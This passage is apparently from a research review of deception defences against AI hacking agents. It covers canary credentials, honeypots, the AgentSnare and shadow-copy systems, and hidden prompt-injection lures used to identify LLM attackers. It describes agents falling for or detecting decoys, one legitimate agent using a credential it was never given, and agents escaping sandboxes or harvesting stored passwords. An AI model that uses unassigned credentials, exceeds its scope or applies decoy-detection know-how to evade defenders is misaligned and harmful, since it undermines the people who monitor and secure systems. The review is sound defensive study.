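The whitepaper also misdescribes the human study in ways that make the contrast between models and people look sharper. It calls the 47 respondents red-teamers and claims that every model fell for traps more often than "the best human attackers", although the human figure of 37% is the average for the whole group. The web page more accurately calls it the human baseline. *Hacking the Hackers* also reports that models took obvious password and key bait 83 to 100% of the time, while people recognised the same bait 46 to 66% of the time. In the original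 results, the 46 to 66% matches how often people *took* such bait. People took a file called "passwords.txt" in 46% of answers and identified it as a trap in 49%, but they identified a planted private key only 22% of the time.

The models took obvious bait more often than people did, but the case for making bait obvious is weaker than it looks. The advice to plant it everywhere also doesn't account for false alarms. Nobody in the questionnaire was doing ordinary work, so we can't tell from it how often an employee or a coding assistant would open a planted "passwords.txt".

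There has been little outside commentary. In *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, hrbrmstr (2026) considers the study a solid contribution but stresses that each model replied once to a fixed prompt, with no tools or memory. Prinos, Brush and Denton left both out deliberately, to study judgement separately from planning and action, and they call for tests that include tools and memory. An agent that can inspect a file's surroundings might recognise more traps, or it might reason itself into opening the file.

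hrbrmstr also points to a conflict with Tracebit's repeat of the Tularosa study using AI attackers, in which a warning about decoys sharply reduced the attackers' success. Brucato (2026), in *Webinar*, likewise reports for Tracebit that a simple warning can dramatically cut the number of full compromises. Honeyquest's respondents knew about traps too, since the questionnaire lets them mark lines as traps, yet the models still took most of them.

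The two results may be compatible, because Tracebit's finding is about how far the attackers got, and Honeyquest's is about how often they chose bait. In the original Tularosa study, warned people made less progress and set off more alerts, but fewer of them tried to log in to a decoy. A warned agent could likewise make less progress while still touching many decoys. Finding out whether it would also use a planted password requires a test on a system where the password can be used.

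## Canary credentials tested against ordinary hardening

A company that finds a page leaking a key can harden its system by closing the page, without using decoys. If it also plants decoys and the next attacker fails, the hardening alone may be the reason. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) separated the two effects by comparing a system defended with decoys against the same system with only hardening.

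The target was a mock service on an isolated network, and its records were invented. A client with a valid key could export the records, and a debugging page leaked such a key. The attacking agent could request pages and use any key it found, but it couldn't run code on the server.

### Decoys beside an open leak

In the first of four studies, Ghifiardi left the leak open and put decoys near it. One was a backup file containing a canary key, and another was an outdated-looking internal service mentioned in the site's documentation. In an "adaptive" version, this service kept offering new leads to waste the attacker's time. The session would end if the attacker used the canary key or touched decoys 12 times.

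The agent touched no decoys in either version. It read the real key on the debug page and exported the records in six requests, which took about a minute.

Ghifiardi ran each version only once, with the same random seed, and both sessions used exactly 8,030 tokens. The agent never reached the part of the system that differed, so the second session probably repeated the first. In a third session, without decoys, the agent found the key but tried wrong export addresses until its three minutes ran out. These sessions therefore show that one agent ignored decoys, but not how often agents do so.

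An agent with a working key has no reason to open a backup file, which explains the result. In Honeyquest, models fell for most of the traps, but the questionnaire showed them every trap, whereas an agent on a network chooses where to look.

### Bait in place of the leak

For the second study, Ghifiardi moved the bait to where the leak had been and ran 20 sessions with each of three versions of the service. The attacker was a model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), limited to eight requests and 90 seconds per session.

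| Version | What the debug page returned | Sessions with records exported | Sessions with the attacker cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened | "Not found" | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened, with a honeytoken | A canary key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Hardening alone stopped every export. The honeytoken produced the results in the last column, because any client that used the canary key lost access for 15 minutes. On the system with only hardening, the defender would have seen only requests for a missing page, which are common on any website.

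The sessions came in groups of three, one per version, with the same task and random seed. Ghifiardi could therefore compare them in pairs using McNemar's test, which is based only on pairs where the two versions had different outcomes. All 20 pairs of baseline and honeytoken sessions differed in the same direction. If the defence made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to favour either version, and the chance of all 20 favouring the same one would be 2 × 0.5²⁰, or about 1 in 500,000. No pair differed between the hardened and honeytoken versions, so there was no evidence that the honeytoken prevented anything further.

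Twenty failures in a row don't prove that an attacker always fails. Ghifiardi used the Wilson interval, which contains every true success rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate. After n sessions without a success, its upper end is

1.96² / (n + 1.96²)

With n = 20, the upper end is 3.84/23.84, or 16.1%. An attack that worked 16% of the time would fail all 20 times in about 3% of such experiments, and one that worked 5% of the time would do so in 36%. Bringing the upper end down to 1% would take about 380 sessions without a success. The same method gives a range of 76% to 99% for the true rate of cutting off the attacker, which was 19 of 20 here.

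The service in this lab had only one planted weakness, and the agent could hardly guess a random key. The true rate of exports after hardening was therefore probably close to zero, which left the honeytoken with nothing to prevent. On a real network with a second leak, cutting off an attacker who used the canary key might have kept it from reaching that leak. Ghifiardi's conclusion that the prevention came from hardening is sound for a system with a single weakness that the defender has already found. A fairer test of the honeytoken would add a fourth version, with a real leak still open and a canary key where the agent will look first.

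The 19 of 20 result also comes from favourable conditions. The instructions told the agent which pages to explore and where to export the records, so it didn't have to find the bait by itself.

In the remaining session, the agent read the page with the canary key but then presented a key that the service didn't recognise. The service refused it, as it would any wrong key, and no alarm went off. This was the only attacker to escape the tripwire. Ghifiardi doesn't explain where the key came from, and the model may have miscopied the canary key or made one up. If it made one up, this is a small example of confabulation preventing an alarm.

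The study also doesn't show that overconfidence set off the other 19 alarms. Ghifiardi didn't measure the agent's confidence. The agent used the real key in every baseline session and the canary key in nearly every session that offered one. A well-calibrated attacker with nothing to lose would have done the same.

### Bait among real secrets

A defender can replace a leaked key with a canary key only after finding the leak. For leaks it hasn't found, the defender can put canary keys among the real ones, so that a thief who takes everything takes those too.

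Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) describes an intrusion that the company detected with canary credentials. In April 2025, an attacker exploited a flaw in one of the company's automated workflows on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and stole the secrets stored there, including canary cloud keys the company had planted. The attacker ran a tool that tests whether stolen secrets work. Testing a canary key alerted the company's security staff, who contained the intrusion within minutes.

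The alarm went off because the attacker was cautious enough to check the credentials it had stolen. The same might have happened with the 14 credentials that OpenAI's agent checked before the attack on Hugging Face. A canary key beside real ones doesn't prevent the theft, though, and Grafana Labs still had to replace all the exposed credentials.

Placement also determines how much the defender learns. Grafana Labs plants some tokens that every code repository can reach and others that belong to a single repository, so an alert can reveal which repository the attacker entered. The security firm Dragos used the same idea on a larger scale, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts, each with different fake secrets, so the use of a secret could point to the provider that had exposed it. Dragos says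 that attackers later used secrets from three providers.

The easier a canary key is to find, the more often somebody sets it off by accident. In a guide to deploying such keys, Tracebit suggests putting one on an engineer's computer but not making it the default, since the engineer's own tools would then use it. The company expects fewer false alarms from a key on the computer of a finance chief, who rarely has reason to use cloud keys.

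### Cutting the attacker off

An alarm can prevent a theft if the response is quick enough. In the third study, Ghifiardi tested this on Google's cloud by giving the attacker a valid key, as if it had already stolen one. The attacker was a script that ran a fixed list of checks and used no language model.

The attacker's key worked at first. Then the attacker logged in to a honeypot running OpenCanary, an open-source decoy program. The honeypot sent an alert to a gateway in front of the records service, and the gateway blocked the attacker 13 milliseconds after the honeypot recorded the login. The attacker's next export failed within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login, although its key was still valid. All 100 requests from a separate legitimate client succeeded.

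An earlier version of the gateway took 266 milliseconds. Both figures are single measurements on a quiet system, so we can't tell how long the delay would be under heavy traffic. But even a delay several times longer would be short compared with the time a language model takes between requests. The agent in the first study took about ten seconds per request, so a block within a second would probably have stopped its next request.

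Scripted attacks leave less time to respond. In September 2026 hrbrmstr also recorded a second operator, which made 34 calls in one second with canary keys stolen from the honeypots. If the calls were evenly spaced, about ten would have got through in 0.3 seconds. They did no harm because the canary keys had no useful permissions, but any real keys stolen with them might have allowed harm.

That operator also used the keys from different machines than the ones used to steal them. Ghifiardi's gateway blocks the client that touches the decoy, so in such a case it would not block the machine used for the theft. The defender would have to trace the canary key back to where it was planted and look for the intruder there. Ghifiardi acknowledges that blocking by network address can also block uninvolved clients, because many clients can share one address.

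Attackers could also exploit automatic blocking by faking alerts to lock out customers. The gateway therefore accepts only signed alerts less than 30 seconds old and rejects repeats. It rejected the forged and replayed alerts that Ghifiardi sent.

### A legitimate agent takes the bait

In the fourth study, teams of attacking agents worked alongside one legitimate agent, whose job was to export records with a key it had been given. Ghifiardi ran four engagements, once each:

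| Agents | Cut off | The legitimate agent |
|---|---|---|
| 8, following a script | 4 attackers | Exported the records normally |
| 6, using the 4-billion-parameter model | 4 attackers and the legitimate agent | Used the canary key |
| 6, using a 9.7-billion-parameter model, with three minutes | None | Ran out of time |
| 6, using the same larger model, with more time | 3 attackers | Saw the canary key but didn't use it |

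No attacker exported any real records, but this wasn't entirely due to the defence. In the third engagement, six agents shared one computer and managed about five steps each before time ran out. In the fourth, all 90 export requests went to an address that didn't exist.

The three attackers in the fourth engagement lost access as soon as they used the canary key, between 39 and 59 seconds after the service gave it out. The gateway refused their next 58 requests. It did not block the other agents, since each had its own identity. This protects innocent clients, but it also lets the rest of an attacker's team keep working. The GTG-1002 attackers divided their work among separate copies of Claude, so a defender against such a group would have to link the copies to one another or catch each one.

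The second engagement is more troubling. The legitimate agent already had the correct key in its instructions, but it fetched the debug page anyway, used the key it found there instead, and lost access as a result.

Honeytokens are expected to raise few false alarms because innocent users have no reason to touch them. The agent used the canary key without any such reason. A person with a working key would seldom look for another, but an agent may try any credential it reads. Of the two legitimate agents known to have seen the canary key, one used it. Two agents are far too few to estimate a rate, but even a small number that behave this way could cause more false alarms than real detections. In the earlier example, a trap catches 8 intruders among a million legitimate sessions. If AI agents ran 100 of those sessions, saw the bait in each, and used it half the time, they would add 50 false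 alarms.

Small models make more mistakes of this kind, and Ghifiardi tested none of the leading ones. But stronger models also use things they weren't given. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, found that in scenarios designed to tempt them, recent Claude models reached outside their isolated workspace in a fifth to a third of cases.

Whether such an alarm is false depends on what the defender wants to detect. The alarm caused by Ghifiardi's legitimate agent was false if the aim is to catch intruders, but correct if the aim is to catch any client using a credential nobody assigned to it. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) proposes using decoys for the second purpose, to detect and stop agents that exceed their scope or escape their sandboxes. A company can use one decoy for both, but whoever receives the alert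 has to work out which problem triggered it.

### Alarms from a company's own software and staff

Harmless software set off decoys before there were AI agents. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2020) warned in *PhantomFS* that programs that index or search files could trigger too many alarms from fake system files. A handful of Grafana Labs employees also set off some of the company's canary tokens while looking around, before they had been told about them. The security team asked them why and marked the alarms as harmless.

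Asking a few colleagues about an alarm is quick, but AI agents may produce many more alarms. Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, reviewed about 16.9 million security alerts for Intezer and found about 73,000 related to AI. Harmless activity caused 94.1% of these, risky but legitimate use caused 5.8%, and real attacks caused 0.02%, or about 15 alerts. None of the real attacks came from a company's own agent. Monthly AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026.

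These alerts came from ordinary detection rules rather than honeytokens, so the 94.1% isn't a false-alarm rate for decoys. But much of the behaviour that triggered them would bring an agent close to a decoy. In one case, an agent that needed a single login token copied every password saved on a Mac into a temporary file. According to Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers*, attempts to access stored credentials made up 56% of the AI-agent activity the company blocked during one week in June 2026, counted by affected machines. Much of this came from a popular add-on that decrypts saved browser data so that an agent can operate the browser.

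An agent that reads every password in a store would trigger a decoy that reacts to reading, but not one that reacts only to use. Defenders can choose either kind. Thinkst's *One for all the models out there!* (2026) describes a decoy entry in the settings file that lists the outside tools an AI agent can connect to. The owner can set it to raise an alarm when an agent connects, or only when the agent tries to use one of the fake tools. Thinkst recommends the second setting for companies whose staff already use such tools.

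Raising an alarm only when a credential is used would have avoided a false alarm in Ghifiardi's fourth engagement, where the legitimate agent saw the canary key but didn't use it. It wouldn't have helped in the second. It also misses intruders who read a decoy but don't use it. Harmless use can still set off an alarm. In a demonstration by Thinkst, a coding assistant called the decoy tool when a user asked it to, even though the company's policy had switched off connections of that kind.

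Another approach is to help legitimate users recognise the decoys. Voris, Boggs and Stolfo proposed writing decoy documents in a language the company doesn't use, so that employees would immediately recognise them as fake. This is unlikely to work on a language model that can read the language. A company can instead tell its agents what to avoid, and Tracebit sells a feature that does this. Tracebit also labels each alert involving AI to show whether the company has approved the agent.

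Both measures have drawbacks. Grafana Labs advises companies to list common token names and locations on an internal wiki, but acknowledges that telling staff about tokens could tip off attackers. Instructions written for agents carry the same risk. The "approved" label could also mislead, since an attacker may use the same product as the staff. The GTG-1002 attackers, for example, ran Claude Code, one of the first two agents that Tracebit's customers could mark as approved.

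Ghifiardi's remedy is to accept some false alarms and limit the harm they do. A client that uses the bait is probably hostile but may not be, so the response should affect only that client and be easy to reverse. A 15-minute block delays a legitimate agent and an attacker equally, and the attacker can resume afterward unless somebody has investigated or the system renews the block. A short block therefore suits a company that has staff watching for alerts at all hours, and would have done little over the weekend when intruders were spreading through Hugging Face's systems.

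How many staff that takes depends on how often innocent agents use bait, and there is little evidence on this. Ghifiardi's service had almost no ordinary traffic, and Grafana Labs has planted tens of thousands of tokens but hasn't published how many alarms they raise. Evidence that attackers take the bait is easier to find. In Tracebit's trials of ARTEX, most runs touched a canary within five minutes. A company could measure its false alarms by planting canary keys where its coding agents work and counting the alarms over a month with no known intrusion.

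## AgentSnare and the shadow copy: attackers that report planted evidence as success

An attacking agent that finds a fake secret on a fake server may tell its operator that it has broken in. A report of success based on evidence the defender planted is called a decoy-grounded claim. Between 2025 and late 2026, researchers moved from planting single lures to building whole fake systems that could lead agents to make such claims.

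### Fixed lures and newer models

In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) designed 15 techniques that exploit weaknesses of language models, such as limited memory and a habit of trusting whatever text they read. One technique used a false log entry to indicate that the machine had no known weaknesses. Another used a chain of 250 nested folders with enticing names, which an agent consistently followed to the bottom over 20 trials.

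One technique made an agent confabulate by planting three files that each pointed to another of the three as the location of missing credentials. An agent running on GPT-4o cycled through the files and began inventing hidden files after three cycles and hidden credentials after eight. A defender could easily notice an agent rereading the same three files.

The main test used 11 practice machines from hacking competitions. PentestGPT, a security-testing agent running on GPT-4o, attacked each machine three times with ten lures in place and three times without. It never got in when the lures were there, which Ayzenshteyn and colleagues report as a 100% success rate for the defense. But without lures it gained initial access to only seven of the machines, so the lures could have prevented break-ins only on those seven.

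Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also tried the lures on forewarned attackers. In tests on single pieces of text, the lures worked 84% of the time on an ordinary agent and 1% of the time on one whose instructions described them, but the forewarned agent also rejected 94% of harmless text. Fine-tuning GPT-4o to spot lures cut their success rate to 11%, but the model then rejected 49% of harmless text. The researchers expected these weaknesses to persist in future models because they come from the way language models are designed and trained.

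Tests on newer models soon cast doubt on that prediction. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapted 13 lures of the same kinds to web applications and tested them on six recent models. On average, the lures affected the agents' behaviour in less than a fifth of their steps. A larger test planted all 13 lures at once and had four models attack 15 applications each. The attacks succeeded in 29 of the 60 model-application pairs with the lures and in 29 without them.

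Agents did not react to eight of the lures and took one or two actions in response to each of the other five. They mostly ignored lures that had nothing to do with the weakness they were pursuing, or dropped them after a quick check. One lure was a claim that the machine had a user named LLM with a weak password. The agent looked at the list of users, found no such name and moved on.

The difference between the two studies may not be due only to the models, since the targets also differed and Wang and colleagues moved many of the lures into web-page comments.

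### A fake machine that grows as the agent explores

Wang and colleagues concluded that fixed lures fail because there is nothing behind them. For example, a fake password with no matching account is exposed the first time an agent checks it. AgentSnare instead gives the agent an entire fake computer and generates its contents as the agent requests them.

A program in front of the real website adds pointers to a fake maintenance login, in places that security testers routinely inspect. The website otherwise works as before, and its real weakness is still there. An agent that follows a pointer and logs in ends up on the fake computer.

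Suppose the agent then tries to read a settings file that doesn't exist yet. A small language model writes one, using a profile of the real application, the agent's earlier commands and a record of every fact the fake computer has already revealed. A map of possible discoveries limits what the file can contain. For example, the file may mention a database and an account, but not an unrelated way to take over the whole machine.

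Before the agent sees the file, an ordinary program checks that the file fits the command, contradicts nothing in the record and leaks no real secrets. If the file fails, the agent gets an error message. If it passes, the program adds the database and the account to the record and uses that record to answer later commands. The agent therefore finds the same file when it looks again, and a file it deletes stays deleted.

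Wang and colleagues trained the small model on simulated attacks. For each command, a larger model wrote three possible replies, and a simulated attacker reacted four times to each. The researchers kept the reply that most often led the attacker to continue exploring the decoy. The trained model has 4 billion parameters, and the system typically answers a command in about 0.16 seconds.

Keeping the facts consistent seems to help. When GPT-6 Luna, a stronger general-purpose model, wrote the decoys using the record, the attacking agent broke into 1 of 15 applications. When GPT-6 Luna answered each command without the record, the agent broke into 4. With no defence, it broke into 6. With so few applications, the difference between 1 and 4 could be due to chance.

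### Half the calls and most of the claims

The main experiment used the same 15 applications from CVE-Bench, a collection of real web applications with serious known weaknesses. The attacker was a newer version of PentestGPT, running on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 or GLM-5.3. Each model attacked each application three times under each defence, with at most 200 tool calls per run. Wang and colleagues counted an application as exploited if any of the three attempts succeeded.

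The AgentSnare paper compares the system with two other honeypots behind the same fake login. Cowrie is an established honeypot that sends scripted replies, and HoneyLLMd uses a language model to write its replies.

| | Cowrie | HoneyLLMd | AgentSnare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tool calls spent on the decoy | 15.6% | 28.4% | 49.9% |
| Share of calls spent there after first entering it | 19.9% | 34.3% | 57.2% |
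| Claims of completion that rested on decoy evidence | 85 of 294 | 369 of 517 | 648 of 724 |
| Applications exploited, of 60 pairs (29 with no defence) | 19 | 13 | 0 |

The first two rows measure different shares of an agent's calls. If an agent makes 100 calls, enters the decoy on the 20th and spends 45 of the remaining 80 there, the decoy received 46% of all the agent's calls and 56% of those after entry.

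With AgentSnare, 89.5% of the agents' 724 claims were grounded in decoys. The other 76 claims were based on something else, compared with 209 such claims under Cowrie. The agents averaged about four claims per run over 180 runs, so they often kept working after a false success.

The zero in the last row is uncertain because the agents could exploit only 29 of the 60 pairs without a defence, so AgentSnare had at most 29 exploits to prevent. By the Wilson method that Ghifiardi used, no successes in 29 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 11.7%. The true rate could be even higher because the same applications and models recur across the pairs.

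The result may also depend on the 200-call limit. AgentSnare leaves the real weakness reachable and relies on the agent using its calls elsewhere. If an attacker had 1,000 calls and wasted half, it would still have 500 for the real target. Wang and colleagues didn't test a higher limit.

The AgentSnare evaluation included an attacker that looks for deception, the agent from *Rouxii*, running on GPT-5.4. Of its claims, 77.6% were grounded in decoys, compared with 96.5% for the ordinary agent on the same model. With AgentSnare in place, it exploited none of the 15 applications, but it had exploited only three without a defence, so this is a weak test of whether AgentSnare can stop a suspicious attacker.

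### A single fake page

*AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) got a much weaker result with one fake page beside a page with a real weakness. A language model wrote the fake page's replies and adapted them to what the agent did. Eight attacking agents, each paired with two models, made three attempts per pairing. Their success rate against the real page fell from 95.8% (46 of 48 runs) to 79.2% (38 of 48).

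Most of the pairings did as well as before. Two agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a fast and relatively weak model, accounted for five of the eight prevented break-ins. AgentTrap also tries to get an agent to hand over its own key to the AI service it runs on. It succeeded in 9 of the 48 runs, and the same two agents were the easiest to trick. Some agents running on Claude models recognised this as an attempt to steal credentials and refused.

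The real weakness in this test was easy to exploit, which left the decoy little time to work. A single page also offers an agent less to explore than a whole computer. Since AgentTrap and AgentSnare were tested on different targets, we can't tell how much each factor mattered.

### Moving the attacker to a copy

AgentSnare and AgentTrap both leave the real target open, so they depend on the agent choosing the decoy. Roh and colleagues' system instead classifies a visitor as an attacker and then sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application, which they call the shadow. Any exploit the attacker finds after that affects only the copy. Shadow honeypots (2005) and honey-patches (2014) diverted attacks in a similar way when attackers were human.

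Before any attack, Claude Opus 4.8 reads the application's code, lists up to ten places where an attack is likely and plans some decoys. During an attack, a router follows fixed rules without using a language model. It treats a visitor as suspect if they send a typical attack string or a burst of requests for missing pages. It confirms the visitor as an attacker if they open a decoy, use a fake credential or send an attack string to one of the listed places.

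Roh and colleagues tested this fixed plan and an extended version in which a language model also planted new decoys during the attack and the router had stricter rules. The two attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, a tool that ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash in these tests. Criminals and state-backed groups adopted ARTEX in 2026.

| | Real targets compromised: no defence | Fixed plan | With additions | Exploits that worked on the copy: fixed plan | With additions |
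|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | 1 | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 21 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 14 |

Only 31 of the 40 runs in the fixed plan's middle cell were valid, mainly because ARTEX used a forbidden web tool in seven of the other nine. None of those seven compromised the real target either.

In many of the runs, the defence diverted ARTEX's exploits to the copy, where they still worked. With the additions, for example, ARTEX exploited the copy in 21 of the first 40 tasks, compared with 20 successes against the undefended target.

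The router usually acted quickly. On the first 40 tasks, the fixed plan confirmed ARTEX after a median of six requests and 27 seconds. Across both sets of tasks, 28 of its 51 valid runs ended in confirmation because ARTEX sent an attack string to one of the listed places, and the other 23 because ARTEX touched something fake. More than half of the confirmations therefore came from ordinary attack detection, which didn't require deceiving the agent.

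The decoys were still a useful backup. Opus 4.8's list missed the page with the real weakness in 17 of 39 plans. In six of those cases, ARTEX had compromised the undefended target and also had a valid run against the fixed plan. The router caught ARTEX all six times, because ARTEX either touched a decoy or attacked another listed place first. In one case, ARTEX sent more than 31,000 requests to a nonexistent page before opening a decoy.

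Roh and colleagues tested for false alarms by running a harmless program that followed links around the site. The router never confirmed it as an attacker in 117 runs. But unlike real customers, the program didn't log in, search or upload anything. A customer wrongly confirmed as an attacker would also lose access to the real site, because the router never sends a confirmed visitor back.

The router could also easily identify the attacker because all of the attacker's requests arrived through a separate channel. On a public website, an attacker who switched to a new address would look like a new visitor.

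### What ARTEX reported

Roh and colleagues checked whether ARTEX passed planted secrets on to its operator. Their software took one 32-character code from each run, looking first in ARTEX's recorded findings, then in its report and then in the output of its commands. In 55 of 110 valid runs, the code was a planted fake. They sorted these runs into three groups:

| Group | What ARTEX did with the fake secret | Runs |
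|---|---|---|
| Reported | Recorded it as a finding and didn't question it | 30 |
| Doubted | Recorded it, but called it a decoy or otherwise questioned it | 7 |
| Only seen | Never recorded it, though it appeared in a command's output | 18 |

In 20 of the 30 "reported" runs, ARTEX had no working exploit on either the real target or the copy, so the false finding came from a lure alone. ARTEX had instructions to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, but it still accepted the fake in 30 of the 37 runs where it recorded one.

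ARTEX may have overlooked the 18 decoys in the "only seen" group rather than recognised them as decoys. Roh and colleagues also coded the runs only once, with a language model's help, and had no second coder check the results. Their software kept only one code per run, so it could have missed other fakes in the same report.

The 30 runs are also only part of the false successes. In 61 runs, ARTEX had a working exploit on the copy but nothing on the real target. If it reported all 61 as break-ins, its operator received a false success in 81 of the 110 runs, including the 20 with lure-only findings.

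Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs against the two versions of the defence. It may be better than ARTEX at judging evidence, but it also had more help. It was instructed to be wary of debug pages, backup files and leaked credentials, and to note any decoys. It also chose which secret to submit, whereas the researchers' software picked one from ARTEX's output. Opus attacked most of the traps in Honeyquest, so a model that readily touches bait won't necessarily report it as genuine.

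### How consistency checks led to doubt

When ARTEX doubted a secret, it had usually compared several replies and found that they didn't make sense together. In one run, a debug page returned the same secret every time and reported success even when ARTEX asked it to connect to a closed port. ARTEX concluded that it couldn't trust the page. In another run, it described a page as "simulated by a Python mock layer, not real".

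Such checks covered only what ARTEX could test. In one run, it found an administrator password and a secret key in the same planted file. It called the password a decoy after failing to log in with it, but reported the key as genuine, perhaps because it couldn't test the key as easily. It also didn't treat the fake password as a reason to distrust the rest of the file.

*ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents recover when a website gives false replies. It ran five models through 225 pairs of attacks. The website had the same real weakness in both attacks of a pair, but it gave only true replies in one and some false replies in the other. The study tested whether the agent could still prove the weakness.

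In one task, the website had a weakness that exposed another customer's shopping basket. The first two replies gave a false owner, but the third was accurate. Of the 21 cases where agents had proved the weakness when all replies were accurate, they still proved it in 13. In another task, the first login token lacked a piece of evidence that later tokens contained, and agents succeeded in 38 of 48 cases.

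In the third task, the software disguised every successful attack of the expected kinds as a failure. Agents succeeded in none of 22 cases, even though there was a way around the disguise. They took a median of 14 more actions than they did with accurate replies, but mostly repeated themselves or switched between attacks that got the same false reply. Doubling the time limit in a separate set of runs didn't help.

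Chen and colleagues hid real successes, while AgentSnare and the shadow copy encourage agents to report false ones. In both cases, an agent can discover the deception only if it gets an honest reply or an inconsistent false one. This is a good reason for AgentSnare to keep a record of its facts, because an agent has much less evidence of deception when every check returns the same believable answer.

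### Deception, not confabulation

ARTEX must have got the secrets in these 30 reports from the defender's decoy, because each 32-character code had about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many for the agent to guess. AgentSnare also labels the evidence it plants, so Wang and colleagues could trace 648 claims back to that evidence.

This method doesn't measure how often ARTEX invents findings. If ARTEX had made up a secret, the code wouldn't have matched any planted value, so Roh and colleagues wouldn't have counted it as a fake.

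The results don't show that the agents were miscalibrated either, because neither study asked them how likely their evidence was to be genuine.

### What a false report is worth to the defender

A defender can't normally read an attacker's report, so a false claim based on planted evidence doesn't raise an alarm. By then, the defender has usually already had a chance to detect the attacker. An agent must log in to AgentSnare's fake computer before finding evidence there, and Roh and colleagues' router must confirm an attacker before sending it to the shadow copy. The false claim can therefore help the defender only through what the attacker does next.

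These experiments show little sign that attackers stop early because they think they have succeeded. On the 20 new tasks, ARTEX kept sending requests for a median of 1,490 seconds after the router confirmed it, nearly all of its 1,500-second time limit. AgentSnare's agents also often made further claims. Two of the jailbreak programs that Soosahabi and Namsani tested did stop early, but they were designed to stop once their judge accepted an answer. Whether a false success ends an attack may therefore depend more on the harness than on the model.

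The operator might also act on the false finding. If ARTEX reports a planted password and somebody later uses it, the defender can detect the login like any other use of a canary credential. But this works only if the planted item can be used somewhere the defender is watching. Neither study includes a case of an operator acting on a report.

There is better evidence that planted weaknesses waste an attacker's effort, which can happen even if the attacker never reports one as real. In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted harmless fake weaknesses in the code of 33 open-source projects. Five models then searched the code for real weaknesses on a fixed budget. They used 31 to 52% of their generated text to check the fakes, and found 39 to 60% fewer real weaknesses than they did in the original code.

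Each fake looks like a dangerous piece of code that runs only if the input meets some condition. No input can meet it, but this is easy to prove only with information the defender keeps secret. In one version, the input must be a whole number x whose square leaves remainder A when divided by N:

x² ≡ A (mod N)

If N = 21 and A = 5, no square leaves remainder A when divided by N. Any number that leaves remainder 5 when divided by 21 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, but a square always leaves 0 or 1. This proof is easy because we know that 21 is 3 × 7. If N is instead the product of two huge secret primes, and the defender chooses A suitably, nobody knows a quick way to tell from N and A alone whether any square leaves remainder A when divided by N.

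The defender needn't hide that decoys are present. When Zhang and colleagues warned an agent about them, it still found 37% fewer real weaknesses than an agent given the same warning and the original code. But the attacker can search a downloaded copy on its own computer, where the defender can't observe it, so these decoys delay an attacker but don't act as a tripwire.

### Compared with simply blocking the attacker

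Roh and colleagues' router could have blocked any visitor as soon as it confirmed that the visitor was an attacker. In the first ARTEX experiment, this would typically have happened within half a minute and would probably have protected the real target just as well. It would also have been cheaper, since the defender wouldn't have needed a second copy of the application. A defender using AgentSnare could similarly block any visitor who logs in to the fake computer.

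Neither study tested a defence that only blocks attackers, and Roh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say whether deflecting attackers is better than blocking them. The deception may therefore deserve less credit for prevention than the comparison with no defence suggests, as in Ghifiardi's lab, where hardening alone stopped every theft.

Deflection could still work better than blocking against an attacker who returns. A blocked agent can detect the failure and try again from another address, whereas a deflected one may spend the next 25 minutes attacking the copy while the defender studies the attack and repairs the real weakness. To test this, the same router would have to block some attackers and deflect others, and let both groups change addresses. If deflection helps, the deflected attackers should take longer to compromise the real target, or do so less often.

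The advantage would disappear if attackers could recognise the copy. Roh and colleagues told their attackers to be sceptical but didn't train them to detect deception or give them a procedure for it. In seven runs, ARTEX encountered a technical name that distinguished the copy from the real target, but nothing in its reports suggests that it understood what the name meant.

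## Shibboleth traps: identifying an agent by what it writes to get past a gate

An ordinary honeypot alert doesn't show whether the intruder is a person, a script or a language model. In late 2024, Palisade Research, a group that studies hacking by AI systems, put honeypots on the public internet to find out how many attackers were AI agents. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes how the researchers hid instructions for language models in the honeypots' welcome messages, files and command output. One instruction mentioned a secret command whose key was the name of the first US president. A script would ignore this, but a language model might answer "Washington".

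A person might answer too, so Reworr and Volkov also timed the replies. In their own tests, agents running on GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, which is too fast for a person to read the message and type a reply. Most ordinary bots were just as fast, so a visitor counted as a confirmed AI agent only if it both followed the instructions and replied quickly.

In about three months, the honeypots recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential AI agents. One of the eight was probably a person, because it often took more than ten seconds between commands. By December 2025, the dashboard for Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* showed 16.6 million interactions, 14 potential agents and 3 confirmed ones. The 14 came from only seven internet addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 attackers. Attempts had passed 21 million by early 2026, with still only 14 potential agents,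 according to a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2026).

These counts are now mostly of historical interest. The honeypots were low-value public servers, which mainly attract mass scanning, and they could detect an agent only if it obeyed the hidden instructions.

### Why hidden instructions stopped working

Developers now train models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model reads. Anthropic shows Claude simulated web pages containing such instructions and rewards it for refusing to follow them. Anthropic put the success rate of these attacks at 1% against Claude Opus 4.5 working in a browser.

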